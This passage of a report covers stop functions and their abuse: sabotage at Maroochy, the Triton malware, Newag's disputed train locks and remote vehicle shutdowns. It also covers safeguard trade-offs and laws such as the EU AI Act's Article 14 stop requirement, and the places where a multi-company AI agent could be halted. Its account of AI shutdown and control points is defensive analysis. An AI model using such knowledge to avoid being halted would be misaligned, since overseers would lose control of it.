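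There is little direct evidence on which of these remedies works best. Asked what would help, respondents to the newer German survey favoured safeguards that can detect a bypass or tell a person from a machine part (72%) and a clear commitment from management (67%). Neither German survey compared bypassing before and after a company made such changes. A company can make that comparison itself by counting bypasses for a few months before and after it repairs a troublesome guard.

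### Records an auditor should request

| Record | Signs of neglect |
|---|---|
| Bypass permits | There are none, although staff describe bypasses; permits have no end date; managers keep renewing the same one |
| Test results for each protection | Tests are overdue; every test for years is a pass; the tester checked the sensor but not whether the machine stopped in time |
| Log of stops and alarms | One device causes most of the stops and nobody has ordered a repair; a device that used to trip often has suddenly gone quiet |
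| Changes to equipment, software and speed | The process has changed, but its limits haven't and nobody has retested them |
| Staffing plans and rotas | The organisation cut a safety post without assessing the risk; one person has taken over two people's tasks; vacancies last for months |
| Checks on overseers | Supervisors look at recordings only after a complaint |
| Drill reports | Drills always happen at the same hour; the same people are always absent; no drill has ever revealed a problem |
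| Records of manual operation | Nobody on the night shift has run the process by hand in the past year |
| Complaints and near misses | The same complaint recurs without an answer; there are no reports at all |
| Purchase specifications | They don't mention how staff will set up the machine or clear faults with the guards working |

If a log suddenly stops recording stops, that deserves particular attention. On the bottle line, the log would show several door-switch stops a shift for weeks, then none from the night someone taped on the magnet. If there is no repair order for the hinge, someone has most likely bypassed the switch.

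The auditor then needs to compare the records with the machines, preferably on an unannounced visit, because staff who expect an inspection can remove most bypasses in minutes and put them back afterwards. The auditor can quickly check a few guards, chosen at random, by having an operator test them with everyone clear of the machine.

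## Preventing abuse by those who hold the switch

People can also use a working stop function to do harm. Pranksters pull train alarms, but the people best placed to misuse a stop often have a legitimate connection to the system. They may have installed it, supplied it or lent the money for it. A password can keep out a stranger but not the company that issued it, so safeguards have to suit the person they are meant to restrain.

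### A contractor's revenge at Maroochy

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, north of Brisbane, Australia, began failing to run when they should have. Alarms failed to reach the central computer, which also lost contact with some of the 142 pumping stations. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* describes how investigators traced the faults to Vitek Boden. He had been site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the stations' radio controls. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down in January. He then drove around the area with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's control computers, sending commands to the stations.

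About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Stopping the pumps was enough to do damage because sewage keeps arriving when a pump stops, although halting a machine is usually the cautious choice.

Staff first suspected installation errors and reinstalled the software, but the settings kept changing. An engineer at Hunter Watertech recorded the radio traffic and found false messages that carried the number of pumping station 14. He gave the real station a new number, so any message still arriving from "14" had to be false. The intruder switched to another number and briefly shut the engineer's computer out of the network. On 23 April, someone using the number of station 4 disabled the alarms at four stations. Police, who already had Boden under surveillance, stopped his car that night and found the equipment, with the control computer set to identify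 itself as station 4.

A jury convicted Boden on 30 counts, and he received a two-year prison sentence. In 2002 an appeal court set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence unchanged, according to Queensland Judgments, a law reporting service.

Boden had never worked for the council, so its hiring checks did not cover him, and Abrams and Weiss found no indication that the council's contract with Hunter Watertech dealt with security. The network could not reliably identify who sent a command, and the equipment recorded too little for anyone to tell sabotage from a fault. Abrams and Weiss concede that someone with Boden's knowledge might have defeated better controls. Better records would still probably have exposed him sooner.

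### Outsiders in a plant's safety controllers

The people behind Triton, the malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, broke in from outside. They targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which carry out the plant's automatic shutdowns. Someone who can reprogram these controllers can stop the plant needlessly or, far worse, keep it from stopping when it has to.

In June 2017 a controller halted part of the plant, and staff took this for an ordinary fault. In August several controllers did the same, and investigators found the malware. The attackers had apparently not meant to stop anything yet, but their code caused one of the controllers' internal checks to fail, so the controllers went into their safe state. In 2022, US prosecutors published charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute. They alleged that the attackers had designed the malware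 to let them damage the plant while the safety controllers appeared to be working normally.

At Maroochy too, staff first mistook a deliberate act for a malfunction. That is a reasonable first guess, since most unexplained stops are malfunctions. But after any stop they can't explain, staff could routinely ask whether someone sent a command or changed the program.

### The dispute over Newag's trains

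A supplier doesn't need to break into a system it built. In 2021 Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland, hired SPS, an independent workshop, to overhaul 11 trains. Newag, which had built the trains, had also bid for the work. In spring 2022 the overhauled trains would not start, and SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why.

The researchers reported that the trains' software contained deliberate locks. According to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs*, a train would not run if its GPS tracker showed that it had spent time at an independent repair company, or if someone had replaced certain parts without a serial number that Newag had approved. Railtarget mentions another function that was supposed to stop a train after a million kilometres, and adds that other railways then reported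 similar experiences. Poland's computer emergency response team judged the researchers' conclusions credible. The researchers got the trains running again, but a member of the group told Gizmodo that in the meantime Lower Silesia's railway had too few trains and was overloaded.

Newag denies all of this in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Are Polish railways safe?"), maintaining that it never built in anything to cause breakdowns or obstruct competitors' repairs. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance brings in only about 5% of its business and every breakdown hurts the reputation it needs to sell new trains. It blames SPS for taking on the overhaul without a licence for the control software, and accuses the researchers of endangering passengers by tampering with a safety system. Newag also says that Poland's competition authority declined to open proceedings in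 2022 and treated the matter as a contract dispute.

The 5% figure is weak evidence, since a lock that steers one overhaul contract back to the manufacturer may be worth having even if the repair business is small. If the researchers read the code correctly, conditions tied to the location of competitors' workshops are also hard to explain as a fault. However, their evidence is about what the software did and doesn't establish who at Newag put the locks there, if anyone did.

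Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that Newag wanted €1.37 million for damage to its reputation, and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains. By mid-2025 Newag had filed a second suit, for copyright violations and unfair competition, and was seeking about $3 million in all, according to Techdirt. Three more trains had recently locked up, and Newag at first refused to unlock them but later relented, according to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*. It is unclear how far either suit had got by late 2026.

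Much may depend on who had a right to examine the software. The EU's highest court has ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program (reconstruct readable code from it) to correct errors, even by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag replies that the railway never bought a licence for the control software, so neither the railway nor its contractors were lawful holders. Newag has argued both that the researchers modified its software and that they didn't. If they changed nothing, Newag can say they corrected no errors, so the ruling doesn't protect them.

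In March 2024, Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau also began auditing another region's contract for 17 Newag trains, including "possible technical solutions" that Newag had applied, according to the bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

### Cars that won't start after a missed payment

Some American lenders fit a starter-interrupt device to the cars of borrowers with poor credit. If a payment is late, the lender sends a signal that prevents the car from starting. In 2014 the New York Times reported that about two million cars had one. It described Mary Bolender, a mother in Las Vegas who needed to take her ten-year-old daughter, who had asthma and a high fever, to an emergency room. Bolender's van would not start because she was three days behind on a payment.

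Lenders argue that the device lets them lend to people they would otherwise turn away, and that it costs less than repossessing a car. Both claims are plausible, and borrowers usually sign an agreement to have the device. But a lender who disables a car can't know what the borrower needs it for that morning, and the borrower may not be safe just because the car is safely parked. Some devices accept an emergency code that lets the borrower drive for another day, which helps if the borrower has the code and it works.

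Lenders also make mistakes. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a company that collected car loans, alleging that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars thousands of times. Other people may also gain control of the switch. In 2010 more than 100 customers of a dealership in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns wouldn't stop. Police traced the commands to a former employee who had used a colleague's password after losing his own access along with his job.

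### What the Norwegian bus tests found

A company can use equipment for years without noticing that someone else can control it remotely. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested what manufacturers could do remotely to two of its electric buses, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. It put the buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them.

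Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. A mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card gave access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. The Dutch bus in the test could not receive remote updates.

Ruter concluded from this access that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable. It did not report that anyone had done so, and it found no evidence of misuse, according to ScandAsia. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures to China. Fortune (2025) omitted the "in theory" qualification, reporting that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". The trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, in *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, treated the affair as an overblown thriller.

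Neither reaction seems right. EVMagz points out that remote updates are common in modern vehicles, so the finding applies to some degree to many manufacturers outside China. But a manufacturer that can change the software controlling a bus's power can very probably stop the bus, whether or not it intends to. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The platform's provider has fixed them, but before that an outsider might have used them to gain some of the access meant for the supplier.

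The bus's simple design made the remedy fairly easy. According to MojaNorwegia, removing the SIM card cuts the connection and leaves the operator in full local control, but it also prevents remote updates and diagnostics. Ruter is instead installing firewalls and delaying incoming signals so that it can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter expects this to become harder with the next generation of buses, whose systems will be more closely connected.

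### The tractors stolen in Ukraine

Remote disabling can also serve the owner. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors, combine harvesters and other machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that the thieves moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where they found they couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

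Many people understandably applauded the shutdown, since the rightful owner wanted the machines stopped, nobody seriously disputed the theft, and a harvester parked in a yard endangers no one. The writer Cory Doctorow objected that the same capability would let the manufacturer, a hacker or a government stop the machines of farmers who had stolen nothing. Both views can be right, because people were applauding one use of the switch, while Doctorow was objecting to who else could use it. The lock was also limited, since the thieves could still sell the machines for parts and were reportedly looking for a way around it.

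### One switch for a whole fleet

A control that can stop every vehicle at once has a further danger that doesn't show up in the average harm it causes. In an invented example, a city has 800 buses and 40 spares. Each bus has its own remote stop, with a 1% chance a year that somebody misuses it or sets it off by mistake. On average, eight buses a year are wrongly stopped, on different days, and the spares easily cover for them.

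If all 800 buses instead shared a single switch with the same 1% annual chance, the average would still be eight buses a year (0.01 × 800 = 8). But all 800 would stop on the same day, about once a century, and 40 spares would be no use. The chance would probably rise too, because a switch that can halt a whole city's buses is more attractive to an attacker or blackmailer.

Something that wasn't built as a switch can also shut a system down. On the evening of 23 June 2026, a fault in a digital communications system stopped trains throughout Germany for about two hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). The trains waited at stations, which is a good safe state, but one fault was enough to stop them all because they all depended on the same system.

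One answer is to limit how quickly a command can stop the fleet. With a limit of 40 buses an hour, a wrongful command would use up the spare buses in the first hour, leaving time to cancel it. But if every bus had a dangerous brake fault, stopping the fleet would take 20 hours. The limit therefore needs an exception for real emergencies, and whoever controls that exception can still stop the whole fleet at once.

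### What each safeguard prevents, and how much it slows a stop

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Commands from strangers and former staff | Seconds, or much longer when a badge or password fails |
| Two-person approval | A stop that rests on one person's grudge or mistake | Minutes; no stop at all if nobody else answers |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Holders of the switch hiding what they did | None if the system records automatically |
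| Written grounds | Pretexts, and reasons invented later | Minutes if due before the stop, none if due afterwards |
| Expiry | A temporary stop that becomes permanent because nobody ends it | None for the stop, but someone must renew it in time |
| Prompt review | A wrongful stop that drags on | None for the stop |
| Local control that survives disconnection | A distant company deciding whether the machine runs | None on the spot, but a remote stop may no longer get through |
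| Contract terms on remote disabling | Stops that serve the supplier's or lender's business | None, if the contract lists the emergencies in advance |

Identity checks would have made Boden's work harder, but they did little in Austin, where the former employee used someone else's valid password. A physical key or a code on each employee's phone would have been a better check. Neither prevents abuse by a supplier or lender, whose staff are who they claim to be.

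A log protects against abuse by insiders only if someone else keeps it. At Maroochy, an engineer had to start recording the traffic after the trouble had begun. If the supplier can switch a machine off, the owner should have its own copy of every remote command, including those that had no effect.

A reviewer needs written grounds for a shutdown to test whether it was justified. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models in June 2026 came with no specific security finding, so outsiders had little to examine. The reviewer should not report to whoever ordered the shutdown, and needs the power to reverse it. How quickly the review must happen depends on how the shutdown affects people, since a borrower can lose their job after a week without a car.

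A stop can safely expire when its end only restores access, as with a car disabled over a loan or a revoked permission. A factory machine must not restart by itself, so only the supplier's right to keep it halted should expire, leaving the restart to a person on site.

Local control gives the strongest protection against a distant supplier, but it also does the most to weaken a justified remote stop. If the dealer's stolen harvesters had come with a switch in the cab that cut the remote connection, the thieves would have used it. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping that switch at its depot instead of in the vehicle. The ordinary stop button should stay in the vehicle and work with or without a connection.

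The buyer should settle in the contract who may disable the machine, for which reasons, after how much notice, and how quickly the supplier must restore it. The contract should also give the buyer the documents and software licences that an independent workshop will need. Newag itself points out that Poland's rail regulator repeatedly urged railways to settle such access in their purchase contracts. If the supplier breaks the contract, the railway may win compensation only years later, so it also needs the technical means to run its trains in the meantime.

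Newag, the trains' manufacturer, has proposed safeguards such as seals on the service connectors and a record of all maintenance on the control software. These would help reveal tampering by outsiders but would do much less to restrain Newag itself, which wrote the software.

### Which safeguards belong before a stop and which after it

Most checks that make wrongful stops rarer also delay necessary ones. Whether a check is worth the delay can be estimated by comparing:

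*W* × *C* × *s* with *N* × *d* × *h*

- *W* is the number of wrongful stops a year without the check, *C* the cost of each, and *s* the share that the check prevents.
- *N* is the number of real emergencies a year, *d* the minutes of delay that the check adds, and *h* the harm done in each of those minutes.

Suppose that two-person approval takes four minutes and prevents 90% of wrongful stops. All the figures are invented.

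| | One machine | A whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops | 1 in 2 years, costing 300,000 each | 1 in 20 years, costing 50 million each |
| Yearly saving from approval | 0.5 × 300,000 × 0.9 = 135,000 | 0.05 × 50,000,000 × 0.9 = 2.25 million |
| Real emergencies | 6 a year, with harm of 20,000 a minute | 1 in 10 years, with harm of 500,000 a minute |
| Yearly cost of the delay | 6 × 4 × 20,000 = 480,000 | 0.1 × 4 × 500,000 = 200,000 |

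Requiring approval does more harm than good for the single machine but is well worth it for the fleet, even though a minute's delay does 25 times as much harm there.

A quicker check may still be expensive if it sometimes fails. Suppose stopping the single machine requires a badge check that takes six seconds and prevents half of the wrongful stops, saving 75,000 a year. The delay costs 12,000. But if the badge fails one time in 20 and each failure takes ten minutes to resolve, the cost rises to about 71,000, which cancels nearly all of the benefit.

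The calculation leaves out injuries that money can't compensate for, and it assumes a second person always answers. For a fleet-wide stop, the organisation could let one person act alone if nobody has replied within, say, two minutes, with an automatic alert to senior staff and the regulator. A malicious insider could still wait two minutes and then stop the fleet, but not secretly.

For an emergency, this suggests the following division:

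- **Before the stop:** nothing at all for a person standing at a machine that stops safely; verified identity for a command from a distance; a second person's approval for a command that would stop a whole fleet or could itself injure people. The organisation has to arrange local control and contract terms long before, since nobody can negotiate them during a fire.
- **After the stop:** written grounds within a day, a prompt independent review, expiry unless someone renews the stop, and penalties for malice but not for honest mistakes. The log should run throughout.

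Safeguards that apply after the fact work best against people and companies that can be identified and held responsible. They don't deter everyone, so a later penalty is not enough where one wrongful stop could be catastrophic. The man who pulled the emergency brakes on an oil train bound for Ukraine in February 2026 will not stand trial because psychiatrists found him legally insane at the time, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Mołdawianin, który zatrzymał pociąg z ropą dla Ukrainy, nie stanie przed sądem* (2026).

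Delaying a shutdown over a late payment or a licence dispute costs money but does not put anyone in danger. The lender or supplier should therefore have to give notice and written reasons, and the borrower or customer should have time to appeal to someone independent before the shutdown. Under such a rule, Bolender's van would have started that morning, and her lender could still have pursued the debt.

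Commands that weaken a protection also need to be checked before they take effect. Boden disabled alarms, and the Triton attackers targeted the controllers that shut the plant down. Staff seldom need to disable alarms or change those controllers in a hurry, so a plant can require two people and a key turned at the controller without delaying anyone who needs to press the stop button.

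## Checking what the law requires

A company can settle many questions about stopping a machine in its contracts and internal rules, but the law decides some of them. Someone checking compliance has to find out who owes each duty, to whom, and from what date, which is easy to overlook. For example, the EU AI Act, probably the best-known law on the subject, requires certain AI systems to have a stop function, but as of December 2026 this does not yet apply to anyone.

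### What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems have uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Others are safety components of products, such as lifts and medical devices, that fall under the product laws listed in Annex I.

When a recruitment agency buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency resells the software under its own name, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

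The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, requires the software company, as the provider, to enable the agency's overseers to understand the system's limits, monitor it, and disregard or reverse its output. The overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

The provider must provide all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a missing stop button is not automatically a breach. A checker should ask for the provider's reasons in writing. Perez points out that the act doesn't define a safe state. For the agency, it might mean that the software keeps every application and staff can still read them before the deadline. A halt that left half the applicants with automatic rejections would not be safe for them.

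The evidence should be in the provider's technical documentation, which must include an assessment of the oversight measures, and in its instructions for use, which must describe them to the deployer. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, gives advice on the article, but it refers to the act as it stood in June 2024, before the dates changed.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

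The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency, as deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This covers most of what research suggests an overseer needs, but the article doesn't mention time. An agency that gave a well-trained overseer 15 seconds for each applicant could argue that it had complied, and a checker would have to reply that "support" includes enough time to do the job.

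The agency must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the agency has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system's use. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority. Perez notes as a weakness that the provider writes the instructions and the act gives the deployer no independent means of finding the risks they leave out.

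The act's clearest order to stop applies to police. When they use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect, they generally need permission from a judge or another independent authority, and must request it within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search immediately and delete the data, and nobody has to judge whether the evidence for stopping is strong enough.

### When the duties begin

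The EU postponed these duties shortly before many of them were due to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of 24 July 2026, confirms the new dates. It left the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows.

| Duty or power | Whom it binds | Applies from |
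|---|---|---|
| Stop and oversight functions (Article 14), for the uses in Annex III | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for products under Annex I | Provider | 2 August 2028 |
| Competent overseers and suspension (Article 26) | Deployer | The same two dates |
| Orders from supervisory authorities (Articles 79 to 83) | Providers, deployers and sellers | 2 August 2026 |
| Measures against general-purpose models (Article 93) | Model provider | 2 August 2026 |

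The delay is 16 months for the uses in Annex III and a year for the products. The EU postponed the dates mainly because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that would assess systems. Legislators thought that keeping the old dates would have raised costs without good reason. A provider that had to prove in August 2026 that its stop was adequate would have had no agreed standard to test it against.

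The main objection is that the act applies to a high-risk system marketed before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, gives the example of hiring software, which may stay outside the act indefinitely if a company markets it before December 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole that rewards companies for selling risky systems early.

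Soares was writing before the final vote, but the adopted text kept the exemption and explained that it applies by "type and model" rather than by individual copy. If the software company sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version in 2029 without the stop function required by Article 14. The exemption existed before the amendment, but the delay gives companies more time to use it.

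How many older systems escape the act will depend on what counts as a significant change. Companies update AI software often, which could bring many of these systems under the act. But the provider is the first to judge whether its own update is significant, and it has a reason to call the update minor. A checker should therefore ask for proof of when the first copy went on sale and for a record of every design change since.

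Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. Until then, a benefits office could run an older system without the act's stop and oversight functions.

### What European authorities can halt

Each EU country must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the act. Under *Article 79*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an authority that finds a breach must order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The authority can give the company no more than 15 working days to do so. If the company doesn't act, the authority itself must restrict,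 ban, withdraw or recall the system.

The articles that follow deal with special cases:

- **Article 80** covers systems that the provider has classified as not high-risk, perhaps wrongly.
- **Article 81** lets the European Commission settle disagreements between countries about a national measure.
- **Article 82** covers a high-risk system that complies with the act but is dangerous anyway. The authority must require the company to remove the risk.
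- **Article 83** covers formal faults, such as missing technical documentation. If the fault persists, the authority must restrict the system or take it off the market.

Article 83 may be the easiest way to enforce the stop requirement, because proving that a provider has no document assessing its stop function is simpler than proving that the function is inadequate.

These powers apply mainly to what companies sell. They can also cover a running system, because the act defines a recall to include disabling the system's use. But Perez finds that no authority can order anyone to press the stop button that Article 14 requires. The deadline of fifteen working days also allows three weeks, and an authority can set a shorter one only after completing its evaluation.

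An authority can already open an evaluation, but the law doesn't require a stop function until December 2027, so until then the authority can't fault a provider for lacking one. It can act only on rules already in force, such as the act's bans on certain practices.

In July 2026 the European Union also made its AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. A single regulator should make more consistent decisions, but a country that sees a danger in one of these systems may have to wait for the office to act.

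The European Commission supervises the general-purpose models themselves. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Driverless machines and the EU Machinery Regulation

The bottle factory's forming machine and conveyor come under a different law, the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), whose safety requirements bind the manufacturer. The regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, and the July 2026 amendment did not change that date.

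Suppose the factory buys a driverless forklift. The regulation classes this as "autonomous mobile machinery" and requires, where relevant, a supervisory function. This function must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of where the machine is and what it is doing, and alert them when a present or approaching danger requires intervention. The supervisor can use it to stop the machine, start it or bring it to a safe position, but not to drive it. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is off.

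That last rule is stronger than anything in Article 14, which requires a stop function but doesn't prevent the system from running when nobody is available to use it. However, the manufacturer can only supply the screen and the controls, so a forklift could meet every design requirement while its supervisor is away.

The July amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping laws. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, manufacturers will therefore work under the new machinery rules without the AI requirements meant to complete them.

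Those additions have to reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and several of the provider's duties, such as reporting serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 26, so as the text stands, the factory would have no duty under the AI Act to appoint competent overseers for the forklift or to suspend it when it seemed dangerous. A checker would have to look for such duties in workplace safety law.

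The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A camera that stops the forming machine when it detects a hand is clearly one, because its purpose is to protect people. A camera that only sorts bottles for quality is probably not, although it could count if its failure endangered someone. The provider defines the purpose, so a checker should compare the stated purpose with how the factory uses the camera. If staff rely on the sorting camera to keep broken glass out of baby food, it is hard to accept that its purpose is only quality control.

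### Cancelling every order at once

Financial regulators wrote rules for stopping automated systems years before the AI Act. The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, applies to brokers who have access to an exchange or give customers access. They must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. With a few exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

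The rule the SEC enforced against Knight Capital is mainly about preventing bad orders. It doesn't expressly require a way to cancel every order at once, and it doesn't specify who must disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Since January 2018, EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. The regulation calls this a "kill functionality". A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill functionality or be able to contact someone who does.

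This would have helped Knight's staff, who could not quickly tell where their trades were coming from. But cancelling orders wouldn't have been enough, because it doesn't undo trades that have already gone through, and a program that is still running can send new orders a moment later. A checker should ask the firm to demonstrate on a test system that it can cancel existing orders and block new ones, and should time both.

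The EU rule describes cancelling orders as an emergency measure but doesn't specify what loss or number of strange orders requires it. That may be sensible, since a loss that would ruin a small firm is routine for a large bank. But it leaves each firm to set its own threshold, and a firm that hasn't done so may be no better prepared than Knight was.

### Public power over a running system in Korea and Vietnam

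South Korea and Vietnam let public authorities intervene more directly. Since 2020, Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to anyone who develops, uses or provides the technology, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to.

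The trigger is simple and doesn't depend on the company's opinion. But the minister responsible for technology can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. A company that never built one might argue that this is good cause for refusing. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every agency holds it and no dedicated organisation supports it.

Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not fill the gap. It lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to carry it out.

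Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Perez considers its division of duties the most complete of any national law in his survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. The authority can require a temporary suspension or a recall when necessary, and doesn't have to wait for the company to fail in its duties.

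Vietnam treats older systems in roughly the opposite way to the EU. These systems must comply within 12 months of the law taking effect, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. Until then, the authority can suspend or end their operation if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. Its power over new systems is narrower in this respect, because it arises only after a serious incident. It would make more sense to let the authority act on a serious risk in either case.

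### Seven of forty instruments

To find out how common such provisions are, Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement:

- the EU AI Act;
- California's AI Transparency Act;
- China's 2023 rules on generative AI and its 2026 rules on human-like AI services;
- Korea's two framework acts;
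- Vietnam's AI law.

Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The others mostly stop a service or someone's use of it. In California, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else.

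The figure of seven in forty depends on what Perez chose to count. He included instruments that mainly govern AI, along with technical standards and companies' own safety policies. He counted a provision if it gave someone the power to order a halt, or required someone to carry one out or make one possible. He left out bills that have not become law, measures that cut off a single user, duties only to report or disclose, and rights to have a single decision reviewed.

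The forty include 13 similar state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counted separately, and a dozen or so standards, principles and company policies, most of them non-binding. If the chatbot laws count as one entry and only national and regional laws and orders remain, seven of 15 contain a binding stop requirement. This result is less striking, but the number that apply to a running system is still three.

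Perez also excluded laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. This matters more, because those laws contain some of the strongest stopping rules, and someone who checked only AI laws would miss them. Texas requires its motor vehicle authority to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition. An AI program that trades shares in Paris comes under the EU's cancellation rule, whether or not any AI law mentions it. The survey therefore shows that laws written specifically for AI seldom provide for a stop, but not how many AI systems are not covered by any stopping rule.

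### What the laws leave open

| | Who must be able to stop it? | Who must use the stop? | On what evidence? | Who may permit a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer's overseers | The deployer must suspend its own use | The deployer's own reason to suspect a risk | Not stated |
| EU Machinery Regulation, driverless machines | The supervisor | Not stated | An alert that intervention is needed | The supervisor can restart it, but no one has to approve |
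| EU trading rules | The trading firm | The firm, with no person named | An emergency, which the firm defines | Not stated |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | Nobody, since the function is only recommended | Whoever receives an agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body | Not stated |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers, by implication | Developers and providers; an authority can also require it | A serious incident | Not stated |

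The last column has the fewest entries. Perez found that none of the forty instruments settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Almost none covers what a company must preserve when it stops a system. The closest is China's 2026 rule, under which a provider that limits or stops a service because of a major security threat must store the relevant records. Without such records, whoever decides on the restart may be unable to tell what went wrong.

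A law can reasonably leave some of this open, because legislators can't name the right person in every company or set one threshold that suits both hiring software and medical devices. But they can require each company to make these choices and write them down. California's refinery rule, for example, at least specifies who may recommend a shutdown and who may order it.

Until more laws do this, a company can comply fully and still have nobody who knows when to stop its system. A checker can ask the company to name the person on duty tonight who must stop the system, the reading or event that would require them to stop it, and the person who would approve the restart. If the recruitment agency has its provider's instructions but can't answer all three questions, it may pass a legal inspection without being ready to stop its software.

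## Stopping AI services that several companies run

A company may know who should stop its software and still be unable to stop it, because other companies run parts of it. This is common with AI agents. The company using an agent often rents the AI model from a second company and a server from a third, and the agent acts on the systems of several more.

In an invented example, the bottle factory has an agent that buys sand. A program on a rented server reads the level in the sand silo and sends it to an AI model in another company's data centre. The model replies with a request, such as an order for one truckload. The program places the order on a supplier's website, pays through the factory's bank, e-mails a haulier and sends the result to the model, which then makes its next request.

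One Friday evening, the silo's sensor fails and reads empty. The reading doesn't change however much sand the agent orders, so the agent orders another truckload every two minutes.

### Six places to halt one agent

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt such an agent. The factory controls the connections and perhaps the agent's server, while other companies control the rest.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves running |
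|---|---|---|
| The model | The company that provides the model | The program may still carry out requests that the model has already made |
| The connections to suppliers, bank and e-mail | The factory | The program may try again or find another route, such as a different supplier |
| The agent's server | The factory or the cloud company | The model keeps serving other customers, and the program can start again on another server |
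| The model's servers | The company that provides the model | The program, and the orders it has already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Processors already in use, because today's export controls cover who may acquire them, not how they run |
| The power supply | The data centre or the electricity company | Anything in other buildings |

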